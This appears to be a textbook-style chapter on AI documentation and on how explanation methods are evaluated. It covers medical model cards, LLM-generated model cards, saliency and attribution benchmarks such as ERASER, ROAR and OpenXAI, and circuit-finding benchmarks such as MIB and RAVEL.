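Some of the most specialised documentation forms come from medicine. Lohachab and colleagues built one of them, SMART, after comparing existing formats and extracting requirements from medical and AI regulations. Its seven sections cover details that a general model card can omit, such as which patients the model is for and when clinicians should not use it.

The most useful addition is a place to list claimed and validated performance side by side. Lohachab and colleagues cite the health-records company Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An independent test found 0.63. With both figures on one card, a hospital would see the gap. If the "validated" field were empty, the hospital would at least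 know that nobody had checked. SMART's sample card, for a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic lung disease, lists a claimed score of 0.78 and marks validation as pending. It also commits the developer to revalidating the model if the score falls below 0.72.

In SMART, different people write, review and publish a card. At each step the software records a hash, a short code calculated from the file, on a public blockchain. If someone later alters the card, the code no longer matches. A matching code proves that the document is the one the reviewer approved, but the figures in it could have been false from the start, and Lohachab and colleagues say that nobody yet independently verifies the "validated" entries. They tested the software with illustrative values, so there is no evidence yet on whether it would help hospitals choose better models.

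Specialised forms can be long. *AID-RT* (Barragán-Montero, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues, 2026) presents a card for radiotherapy with 198 fields, 131 of them compulsory. The card is this detailed because scanner settings and the patient's position can change a model's results, and general forms don't cover them. The group of 16 specialists invited more companies to comment once the draft was nearly final, and vendors asked for fewer compulsory fields. The group then made contact details and some facts about the model's design optional, but kept the scan settings of the training data compulsory.

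### Documents that software can read

A form with 198 fields is easier to use if software can search it. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, a model card is a text file with a metadata block at the top. The block lists facts such as the licence and the base model under fixed field names, so a program can find every model with a given licence.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and software libraries that make up a product, with their versions and the connections between them. If a dataset turns out to contain stolen medical records, a deployer can search its inventories for every product that depends on that dataset. The two main standards for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI. CycloneDX added a structure for model cards in version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI systems and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024.

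Fields can also link to outside vocabularies. SMART identifies chronic lung disease as 255573, its number in OMOP, a shared format for health records. A hospital that uses OMOP can run the card's definition of a suitable patient on its own records to count the patients who match. If the definition were free text, someone would first have to translate it into a search, and two hospitals might translate it differently.

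These formats work only if developers fill them in. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tried to use the metadata on Hugging Face to separate original models from modified copies, and found that some cards did not clearly identify the base model. The sources used to write a card can also disagree. For OpenAI's speech recogniser whisper-large-v3, the associated paper gives 80 frequency channels for the audio input, but the configuration file that the software reads gives 128, so a card that took the number directly from that file would be correct.

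### Letting a language model write the card

Several research groups now have language models write entire cards. A program collects the available material, usually a research paper and the files published with the model, and finds the passages relevant to each field. A language model then fills in the field from those passages. The researchers compare the finished card with a reference card or have other models grade it.

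For the largest of the 2026 benchmarks, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, assembled 2,541 models and datasets that each had a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. Their software cut the documents into overlapping pieces and rated each piece from 0 to 4 for relevance to the fields of the card. Three small language models wrote drafts, and larger ones checked these against the sources and merged them into reference cards. Ten models, two of which had helped to build the reference cards, then had to produce the cards from the paper alone. Zhang and colleagues measured completeness as follows:

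completeness = fields filled in both cards ÷ fields filled in the reference card

Three AI judges also rated a sample of the cards from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and support in the sources. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored highest, averaging 4.55 for model cards and 4.30 for data cards. It filled 79% of the expected fields in model cards and 70% in data cards. GPT-5-Mini came second for quality on model cards, at 4.28, but filled only 22% of the fields. Completeness across all ten systems averaged above 70% for explicit facts such as model details, and below 50% for ethical considerations and maintenance.

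Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between sticking to the sources and filling in the card, but their results don't show this clearly, since the same model came first on both. Its scores are also less impressive because the researchers had used it to select the passages for the reference cards. None of the ten models was among the strongest of 2026, so current ones may do better.

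Toma and colleagues compared generated cards with human-written ones for 48 popular models on Hugging Face. A jury of language models found no errors in 26 of the generated cards and one to three faulty sections in each of the others. The researchers did not check the jury's verdicts by hand. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and 23% were plausible but unsupported guesses.

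They also counted the fields that each kind of card left empty:

| Field | Empty in human-written cards (of 48) | Empty in generated cards (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 33 |
| Preparation of evaluation data | 36 | 20 |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 | 16 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |

Across all 32 fields, the human-written cards had 512 gaps and the generated ones 530, about a third of the total in each case. Automation therefore changed which fields had gaps but did not reduce the number of gaps. This was a demanding comparison for the software, though, because Toma and colleagues chose only human-written cards of at least 1,000 words. Automation would help far more if a developer would otherwise publish no card.

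Another way to fill a gap is to borrow from similar models. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *AdaQE-CG*, built a program that first searches a model's own documents and then, for fields still empty, writes an answer based on other models' cards. It never borrows facts such as the developer's name, but it borrows intended uses and limitations. Borrowing these is risky because two models of the same design can fail in different ways if their training data differs. Google's teams had already copied wrong answers manually from card to card.

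Two AI judges rated the program's cards highly and ranked its data cards above those prepared by human annotators. However, two groups of master's students ranked the annotators' cards first on every quality, for both models and datasets. One group gave the annotators' data cards an average of 3.70 out of 5, compared with 2.74 for the program's. High marks from AI judges, including those in MetaGAI, may therefore be weak evidence that people would find a card useful.

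### Does automation defeat the purpose?

A small study gives some support to Gebru and colleagues' objection that automation lets creators skip the thinking. In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) asked 12 AI practitioners to fill in a model card for use by a tool that checks systems against AI policies. The practitioners took 28 minutes on average and described the work as mentally demanding but highly valuable for reflecting on their system's design. These are opinions from people trying a new tool, and the study's main results don't include any later changes to the systems.

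Many developers write no documentation, or leave the difficult fields blank. Zhang and colleagues argue in *MetaGAI* that the thousands of small teams publishing models lack the capacity to document them carefully. An accurate draft helps a reader who needs to know a model's licence or training data, even if nobody reflected while producing it.

Both sides can be right, since one is concerned with the writer and the other with the reader. But improving the language models will not resolve the objection, because the programs work from papers and files that exist only after the model is built, when it is too late for the questions to change the team's plans. Generated cards also cannot include doubts that the team never wrote down. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating the cards as drafts for people to review. A reviewer may find it easier to approve a fluent paragraph about ethical risks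 than to notice what it omits, so it would be safer to divide the work as Pushkarna and colleagues suggest and leave such questions to the team.

Software can also help after people have worked out the content. Toma and colleagues built a second program that only rearranges an existing card into the standard sections. It lost a median of 4.5% of the original points, and about one section in ten needed correction because the program had invented or misread something. Yang and colleagues' tool reviews cards that people have written, comparing each one with five major policies in under two minutes for about $3.

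## How are explanations of single predictions tested?

When a permit checker rejects an applicant's plans, the applicant wants to know why, but a model card doesn't explain individual decisions. Many tools explain a decision with a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) by how much it contributed to the output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap called a saliency map.

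Suppose a very simple checker gives each plan a rejection score, adding 2 points for every missing smoke alarm and 0.5 for every unlabelled window. A plan with one missing alarm and six unlabelled windows scores 5:

2 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 5

One explanation uses the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as an input changes. The gradient is 2 for alarms and 0.5 for windows, so alarms look more important. Another explanation multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which gives 2 for the alarm and 3 for the windows, so the windows look more important. Both are correct. An applicant with time to fix one fault should add the alarm, while a manager who wants to know what made up most of the score should look at the windows.

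The correct explanation depends on the question, even when anyone can read the model's formula. Explanations of a neural network are harder to check because nobody has a list of the features the network relies on. Software can calculate the network's gradient, but the gradient describes only tiny changes around one input. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out that anyone who had a list of those features would not need a method for estimating it.

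Benchmark designers have no known correct explanation to compare against, so they need a substitute. The easiest is to ask people whether the heatmap looks right, but that measures how plausible the explanation is, and the aim is to measure how faithful it is to the model.

### Deleting the evidence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, measured both. They assembled seven collections of English text in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer, such as the phrases in a film review that show whether the critic liked the film. They call such a passage a rationale. Comparing a method's highlights with people's marks tests plausibility. To test faithfulness, they delete the highlighted words, or everything else, and run the model again:

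comprehensiveness = p(y given x) − p(y given x without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(y given x) − p(y given the rationale alone)

Comprehensiveness is how far the model's probability for its original answer drops when the highlighted words are removed from the text, and sufficiency is how far it drops when only those words are kept. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that a review is positive, and the explanation highlights "a joy from start to finish". Without that phrase, the probability falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. With only that phrase, the probability is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, so this one does well on both.

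A low comprehensiveness score is harder to interpret. If the review also contains "I loved every minute", the model might still be 0.88 confident without the first phrase. Comprehensiveness would then be only 0.02, even though the model had used the first phrase when it was present.

Some methods score every word instead of choosing a passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. The table compares two such methods, attention and LIME, with random scores on three of the collections. Attention uses weights inside the network that control how much each word feeds into the next step. LIME makes many altered copies of the text, records the model's answers and fits a simple formula to them.

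| Text | Method | Agreement with people's marks | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Fact-checking | Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Fact-checking | LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Fact-checking | Random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |
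| Medical trials | Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| Medical trials | LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.128 |
| Medical trials | Random | 0.014 | −0.001 | −0.026 |

The medical trials show how far plausibility and faithfulness can differ. The words selected by attention included much of the evidence that people had marked, but deleting those words affected the model no more than deleting random ones. However, the model performed poorly on this task, so perhaps no small set of words affected it much. The negative sufficiency scores mean that the model was more confident when given an excerpt than when given the whole article.

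LIME had the best comprehensiveness scores on six of the seven collections. This may be partly because LIME builds its explanations by altering the input and recording the effect, which is close to what the test does. DeYoung and colleagues called their metrics a starting point and said the best way to measure faithfulness was an open question.

ERASER also covers only explanations that are excerpts from the input. Two of its collections came with explanations that people had written in their own words, but the benchmark leaves those out. Language models can now explain their answers in prose, which is harder to check with a deletion test. If a model writes "I rejected this plan because bedroom 2 has no alarm", there is no highlighted patch to delete, so a tester would have to draw in the alarm and see whether the decision changes. If the model still rejects the plan, its explanation may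 have been false, or the plan may have had a second fault that was enough for rejection.

### Retraining after each deletion

Deleting words or pixels produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, and a model may fail on them only because they are unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect with an image classifier that was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there. Of the 76 points of accuracy that the original model lost, about 63 were therefore due to the pictures being unfamiliar.

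Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), makes that correction. An attribution method ranks the pixels in every training and test picture. The researchers replace the top 10% with the average colour, train a network from scratch on the altered pictures, and measure its accuracy. They repeat this at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The faster accuracy falls, the better the method has found the informative pixels. For comparison, they also remove pixels chosen at random or by a Sobel filter, which finds edges without using the model.

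The first test used artificial data with 16 columns, only four of which were informative, and a ranking that deliberately put the useless columns first. When columns were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the columns had been removed and the informative ones started to go.

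Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop are popular methods, but all three did worse than random at every level on all three collections of photographs. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and Guided Backprop discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps from several noisy copies of a picture, did not help. But two related methods did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

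ROAR can require hundreds of training runs, so nobody is likely to use it to check heatmaps from a large commercial model. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, a total of 2,700 runs. Some of those datasets were for a companion test that kept the important pixels instead of removing them. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each. Even that was too much retraining for ImageNet, so its results are for CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images.

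A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the one that needed explaining. The permit model, for example, relies on the architect's title block instead of detecting smoke alarms. A faithful method would highlight the title block. ROAR would then blank it out and train a new model, which might learn to detect the alarms and do just as well, so the faithful explanation would get a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly criticises ROAR as measuring which features matter in the dataset more than how a particular model works.

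Hooker and colleagues accept that retraining changes the model, but argue that if accuracy drops sharply, the original model probably used the missing pixels too. This argument is reasonable for methods that score well but weaker for those that score badly. They also noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered dots. Neighbouring pixels are often alike, so a retrained network may be able to compensate for scattered gaps. Some methods may therefore have scored badly because of the pattern of their highlights, even if the highlighted pixels mattered to the original model.

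### Scrambling the model

Another approach, which takes far fewer resources, is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down, and compared the new heatmaps with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it could only guess on new pictures. If a heatmap for a CT scan looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

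One test replaces a model's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. Gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the last image-processing layer. Guided Backprop failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which helps to explain their appeal, since people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

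With Integrated Gradients, the bird remained visible after several layers had become random, and the scores still resembled the originals when plus and minus signs were ignored. But when the signs were included, the correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost at once. Someone judging by eye could have missed a complete change in which pixels counted for and against the answer.

Gradients passed these checks but did worse than random on ROAR. The two results are compatible, because randomisation tests only whether an explanation depends on the model at all. A method that used the weights to generate a meaningless pattern would also pass, since new weights would give a new pattern.

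Whether a saliency method fails a sanity check can depend on the choice of pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, with models trained to recognise different ones. Gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the object that determined the answer, and their heatmaps looked different from those of a random network, so Guided Backprop passed the modified check. When a picture has a single object on a plain background, two very different models may produce similar heatmaps because there is little else to highlight.

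Researchers still use the original randomisation check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a new image classifier, and found little similarity between heatmaps before and after randomisation. It concluded that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but passing the check does not establish this.

### Planting the reason

Researchers can also create a task in which they know the reason for the right answer, but a model may reach that answer another way. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four columns, A to D. The labels depend only on A and B, but C closely tracks A, and D closely tracks B. A model could use C and D instead and still be very accurate. An explanation of that model that named C and D would be faithful, but it would be scored as wrong on a benchmark whose answer key lists A and B.

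They respond by generating artificial data in which the columns are independent, so that no column can stand in for another. They prove that the most accurate possible model for such data must use the planted reasons, but the proof doesn't cover every fairly accurate model. The two models supplied with their artificial dataset are right about 82% and 90% of the time, so at least the weaker one isn't covered.

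In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured which parts of a picture a trained model responds to. They drew 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and produced 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures. For each test picture, they removed one part at a time and recorded how much the model's score for the species fell. They checked whether an explanation ranked the parts in the same order as these drops in score.

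The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a picture of a bird without a beak resembles the training data. This avoids the problem that led to ROAR, and one round of training is enough to test many attribution methods. Redundancy is still a problem, because removing the beak may change very little if the model can also recognise the species from its tail. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the model handles each part separately, which it may not do.

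Researchers tested 24 combinations of explanation method and model. The methods tended to find the important areas of an input, but every combination did poorly at ranking those areas by importance. The methods' relative performance also changed from one network to another, so a developer can't assume that the best method for one model will be the best for the next.

ProtoPNet, a model designed to be interpretable, explains its answers by pairing a patch of the new picture with a similar-looking patch from a training picture. Of 1,000 patches that Hesse and colleagues examined, only 510 touched the same body part as their partners, and 263 touched no part of a bird.

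Success on cartoon birds is weak evidence that a method will work on photographs, and Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images as well. Failure is more informative, because the pictures are simple and fully controlled. Planted answers also help test methods that trace circuits inside language models, because researchers can build a small network that carries out a known procedure.

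### Two toolkits

Researchers began to package the many available tests together. OpenXAI, one such package, covers tabular data such as loan applications and medical records. Its main comparison used six attribution methods and 11 metrics of faithfulness, stability and fairness. The fairness metrics compare the quality of explanations for different groups, much as disaggregated evaluation compares accuracy. On census data, two methods showed especially large gaps in faithfulness between men and women.

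For some of the faithfulness tests, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression, a model simple enough that its weights can serve as the ground truth. On a set of home-loan applications, gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients ranked the columns perfectly, with a correlation of 1.000, and LIME reached 0.946. SHAP, a popular method that divides credit among the inputs using a formula from game theory, reached only 0.291, as did gradient × input, the calculation that gave 2 and 3 in the permit example.

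These results are weaker evidence about SHAP than they seem. The benchmark treats the weights as the right answer, but they answer only the applicant's question, where the answer was the alarm. A method that answers the manager's question gets a low score even if it calculates the answer correctly. Integrated Gradients normally multiplies by the input too, but OpenXAI ran it without that step.

Another of OpenXAI's tests adds a little random noise to the top-ranked columns and measures how much the prediction moves. This also favours gradients. In the permit example, a small change to alarms moves the score four times as much as the same change to windows. If the test set each input to zero, the score would fall by 3 for windows and by 2 for alarms. Two reasonable tests would therefore favour different explanations, even for a model with only two inputs.

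Methods can also do well on faithfulness and badly on stability. These are results for a neural network that predicts heart disease:

| Method | Effect of adding noise to the top columns (higher is better) | Instability, logarithmic scale (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.089 | 5.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.085 | 4.11 |
| LIME | 0.088 | 26.56 |
| SHAP | 0.073 | 16.77 |
| Random scores | 0.047 | 11.76 |

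LIME ranked near the top for faithfulness, but its explanations were far less stable than random scores. The stability test is severe because it divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. The testers changed the inputs by only about 0.00001, so even a slight change in an explanation produces a huge score. Still, a doctor would have reason to worry if the explanations for two almost identical patients differed noticeably.

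Quantus has a wider range of tests and was at first mainly for images. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Quantus*, collected more than 30 metrics and sorted them into six categories. Each can penalise an explanation that is faithful:

| Category | What it scores | How a faithful explanation could do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether changing important features changes the output | Another feature carries the same information |
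| Robustness | Whether the explanation stays similar after a slight change to the input | The model's reasons change even though its answer doesn't |
| Localisation | Whether the highlights fall on the object | The model relies on the background |
| Complexity | Whether the explanation uses few features | The model uses many |
| Randomisation | Whether the explanation gets worse as weights or labels become random | The picture has only one thing to highlight |
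| Axiomatic | Whether the method obeys chosen mathematical rules | The rules don't fit the question |

Localisation scores are the easiest to misread. If a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an explanation that correctly shows this would score badly, even though a developer needs to see it.

A single metric's results can also depend on its settings. A deletion test, for example, must replace the deleted pixels with something, such as black or a blur. Hedström and colleagues show that this choice affects how four methods rank, and the software warns users to think about such settings. A developer who tries several settings and reports only the best score can mislead readers even if that score is accurate.

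### How much do the metrics disagree?

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest comparisons in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, evaluating 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics on photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes. Counting the different models and datasets, they examined 7,560 combinations. They tested whether metrics meant to measure the same quality, such as faithfulness, give a method similar ranks.

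For images, one study tested whether the ranks that different metrics gave a method were significantly closer together than random ranks would be. For three methods, including a version of SHAP, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. For four others, they agreed in only about 27% of cases. One of those four was occlusion, which covers part of the input and measures the effect. At the threshold used, random ranks would agree about 10% of the time, so 27% is better than chance, but not by much. Changing the dataset or the type of network had little effect on the overall level of disagreement.

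Agreement between metrics can be misleading too. The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues suspect that they share a flaw. The metrics treat each pixel separately, so they rate a compact patch as more complex than a few scattered dots, although most people would find the patch easier to understand.

Klein and colleagues also found no substantial gain in faithfulness from VarGrad, one of the methods that clearly did best on ROAR. This suggests that a method's success on ROAR may not carry over to other measures of faithfulness. The finding isn't a failed repetition of the ROAR experiment, because they did not use ROAR.

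They recommend ranking the methods separately on each metric, then reporting the average rank and how much the ranks vary. On this basis, they favour Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many starting points instead of using one blank image. Reporting the variation is better than giving a single score. But the average still gives weight to metrics that may be wrong, and a method could rank first by doing fairly well on all of them without being the most faithful. The field has still not settled on a standard. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of input, such as text and images, describes inconsistent evaluation as a significant barrier to standard metrics.

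A developer who puts a heatmap in a model card should name the method and its settings, say which test it passed on which model, and give the score that random highlights got on the same test. A deployer with a specific suspicion can often test it without a heatmap. For example, a city could check whether a permit model relies on the title block by pasting one firm's title block onto another firm's drawing and running the software again. Thinking to check the title block is harder. An attribution method might help with that, but only an experiment with human users can show whether it does.

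## How are methods that look inside language models tested?

A heatmap shows which parts of an input affected the answer, but not what the model did with them. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work that out by studying a network's internal parts, mostly in language models. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation vector, and revises the list layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one word's vector to another's, and another block that processes each vector separately.

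Researchers often test these methods on the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, usually gets this right, and in 2023 Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Researchers call such a subset of components, together with the connections between them, a circuit.

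Researchers use activation patching to test whether a head belongs to the circuit. They run the model on a second sentence with different names, record the head's output, and substitute it into the run on the first sentence. If the model now predicts a name from the second sentence, the head was carrying information about who gets the apple. If the prediction doesn't change, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may provide the same information.

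A single number in an activation vector usually plays a part in many concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the vector as a few active features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the vector from those features. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where x is the original vector, x̂ the rebuilt one and h the list of feature activations. A larger λ pushes the autoencoder to use fewer features. Nobody tells it which features to look for. People or language models label them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one, so a feature might end up with the label "Golden Gate Bridge".

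As with heatmaps, nobody has a known correct explanation of a real model to check these methods against, and for years each team chose how to score its own method.

### A common test for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, so that everyone would use the same models, tasks and altered inputs. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model stores a particular variable. The four tasks are the Mary-and-John sentences, sums of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Researchers had studied the first two heavily and the others hardly at all. Four of the five models are public and range from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The team appears to have trained the fifth to contain a known circuit. Entrants upload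 their results to a leaderboard, which scores them on private test data.

The circuit track measures faithfulness as a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

N is the whole network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every component patched. The quantity m is how strongly the output favours the right answer over the answer that would be right for the altered input. To measure m(C), the testers leave the circuit alone and patch everything else. Suppose the whole network favours "Mary" by 4.0, the circuit by 3.3 and the fully patched network by 0.5:

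(3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8

The circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour. Subtracting 0.5 from both numbers denies the circuit credit for a preference that exists without it.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some components make the right answer less likely and a circuit may leave them out. A circuit that favoured "Mary" by 4.7 would have a faithfulness of 1.2. A score above 1 is good for someone looking for the parts that help the model succeed, but an accurate description of the model should score exactly 1. Mueller and colleagues gave these two aims separate scores because they found that earlier papers had mixed them up.

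Both scores combine results over many circuit sizes, since almost any method can raise faithfulness by including more of the network. A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections up to all of them. Plotting faithfulness against k, the share of connections included, gives a curve, and the scores are areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and zero is best. The testers approximate each area by joining the ten points with straight lines.

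This arithmetic gives large circuits most of the weight. Circuits with more than half of the connections account for half of each score, and those with less than 1% of the connections account for about a hundredth of it. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the entire network would still get a CMD of 0.75, and selecting connections at random scores between 0.68 and 0.75. People can study only small circuits by hand, so a good CMD is weak evidence that a method finds circuits anyone could understand.

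### Which circuit methods won

Patching every connection separately would take a vast number of runs, so edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. The version that did best overall uses Integrated Gradients, starting from the altered input instead of a blank image. On the Mary-and-John task with Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.01 (lower is better). On the harder set of science questions it was 0.22, far better than the 0.74 for random selection.

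With Gemma-2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, the same method had a CMD of 0.04 and a CPR of 3.20 on the Mary-and-John task. The method must have selected different circuits for each score, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 3.20 are on average at least 2.20 away from 1, not 0.04. The circuits that scored 3.20 favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the model does, so they describe the model poorly.

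Methods can be checked more directly on the model whose circuit is known. Their score there is the chance that they rank a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. The overall winner scored 0.71. A simpler version, which patches in average activations, scored 0.78, although its CMD on GPT-2 Small was worse, at 0.29 against the winner's 0.03. This is only one small model, but the result suggests that the most faithful circuits aren't always the closest to the true circuit.

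Later in 2025, the organisers of a workshop on language-model interpretability ran a competition on the benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and raised the best CPR for GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task from 2.30 to 2.43. Another team dropped connections whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful in different samples of the data. This method had some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, far worse than an older method's 0.09. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner.

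### Finding where a model keeps a variable

The second track tests whether a method can find where a language model stores an intermediate variable, such as the 1 carried when adding 27 and 15. The entrant supplies a location in the network, a way of converting the activation vector there into features, and a list of the features that are supposed to hold the variable.

To test a method, testers take the features that supposedly represent a variable and copy them from one run of the model into another. For example, adding 27 + 15 requires carrying a one, but adding 25 + 13 does not. Testers copy the supposed "carry" features from a run on 27 + 15 into a run on 25 + 13. If the model then answers 48 instead of 38, as a person who wrongly carried a one would, the features behaved like the carry variable. A method's score is the share of such swaps that change the output as expected, or leave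 it alone when it should stay the same.

*MIB* took some of its material for this track from an earlier benchmark, *RAVEL*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024). *RAVEL* covers five types of thing, including 3,552 cities, and asks whether a method can separate facts about the same one. If a feature holds only a city's continent, then giving Paris the value for Tokyo should make the model say that Paris is in Asia, while it still says that people there speak French. The Cause score is how often the intended fact changes, and the Isolation score is how often the other facts stay put:

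Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Isolation)

A feature that swapped everything about Paris would score 1 for Cause and 0 for Isolation, and one that did nothing would score 0 and 1. Both would average 0.5, so a method can score near 0.5 on this benchmark without separating anything. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible, because a model might not store two facts separately.

Their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 favoured a version of distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses labelled examples to learn new directions in the activation space such that swapping values along them has the intended effect. The table gives average scores from *MIB*, in per cent, for DAS and three alternatives. In the table, "neurons" are the untransformed numbers in the activation vector. The same procedure learned which neurons and which SAE features to swap.

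| Variable | Model | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | Gemma-2 2B | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Position of the right option | Gemma-2 2B | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Answer given | Gemma-2 2B | 95 | 84 | 73 | 61 |
| Carried one | Gemma-2 2B | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| Carried one | Llama-3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

DAS came first overall, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE features were no better than neurons. DAS has an advantage because it trains separately for each variable on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. However, it can find only what researchers think to look for, while an SAE could in principle find a feature nobody expected, such as one for the architect's name on a permit application. The SAE's result against neurons is harder to attribute to an unfair comparison, because both went through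 the same selection procedure and SAE features were supposed to be better candidates.

The methods may have scored low on carrying because they missed the variable, or because Gemma-2 adds numbers without carrying. The benchmark assumes that the model follows a procedure like the one taught in school, so every method, even a good one, will score low on a model that doesn't.

One team in the 2025 competition improved on DAS by allowing curved transformations as well as straight ones. For the continent variable in Llama-3.1, the average score rose from 75 to 83 or 84. But Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible transformation can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have, because the transformation can itself learn to compute the variable. They ask for further checks before anyone treats these gains as discoveries about the model.

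### Models with the answer built in

Researchers can also test a method on a model built to work in a known way. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Because the researchers wrote the program, they know what every component of the network does. However, the compiled networks look little like trained ones, and the compiler's developers expect that nobody will ever use it to produce a full language model.

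*InterpBench* (2024) tests several ways of finding circuits on 86 small transformers trained to follow known circuits, many of them from *Tracr* programs. The networks' weights come from training, but the correct circuits are still known. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, performed substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network. There was no statistically significant difference between ACDC and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, the family of methods that later did best in *MIB*.

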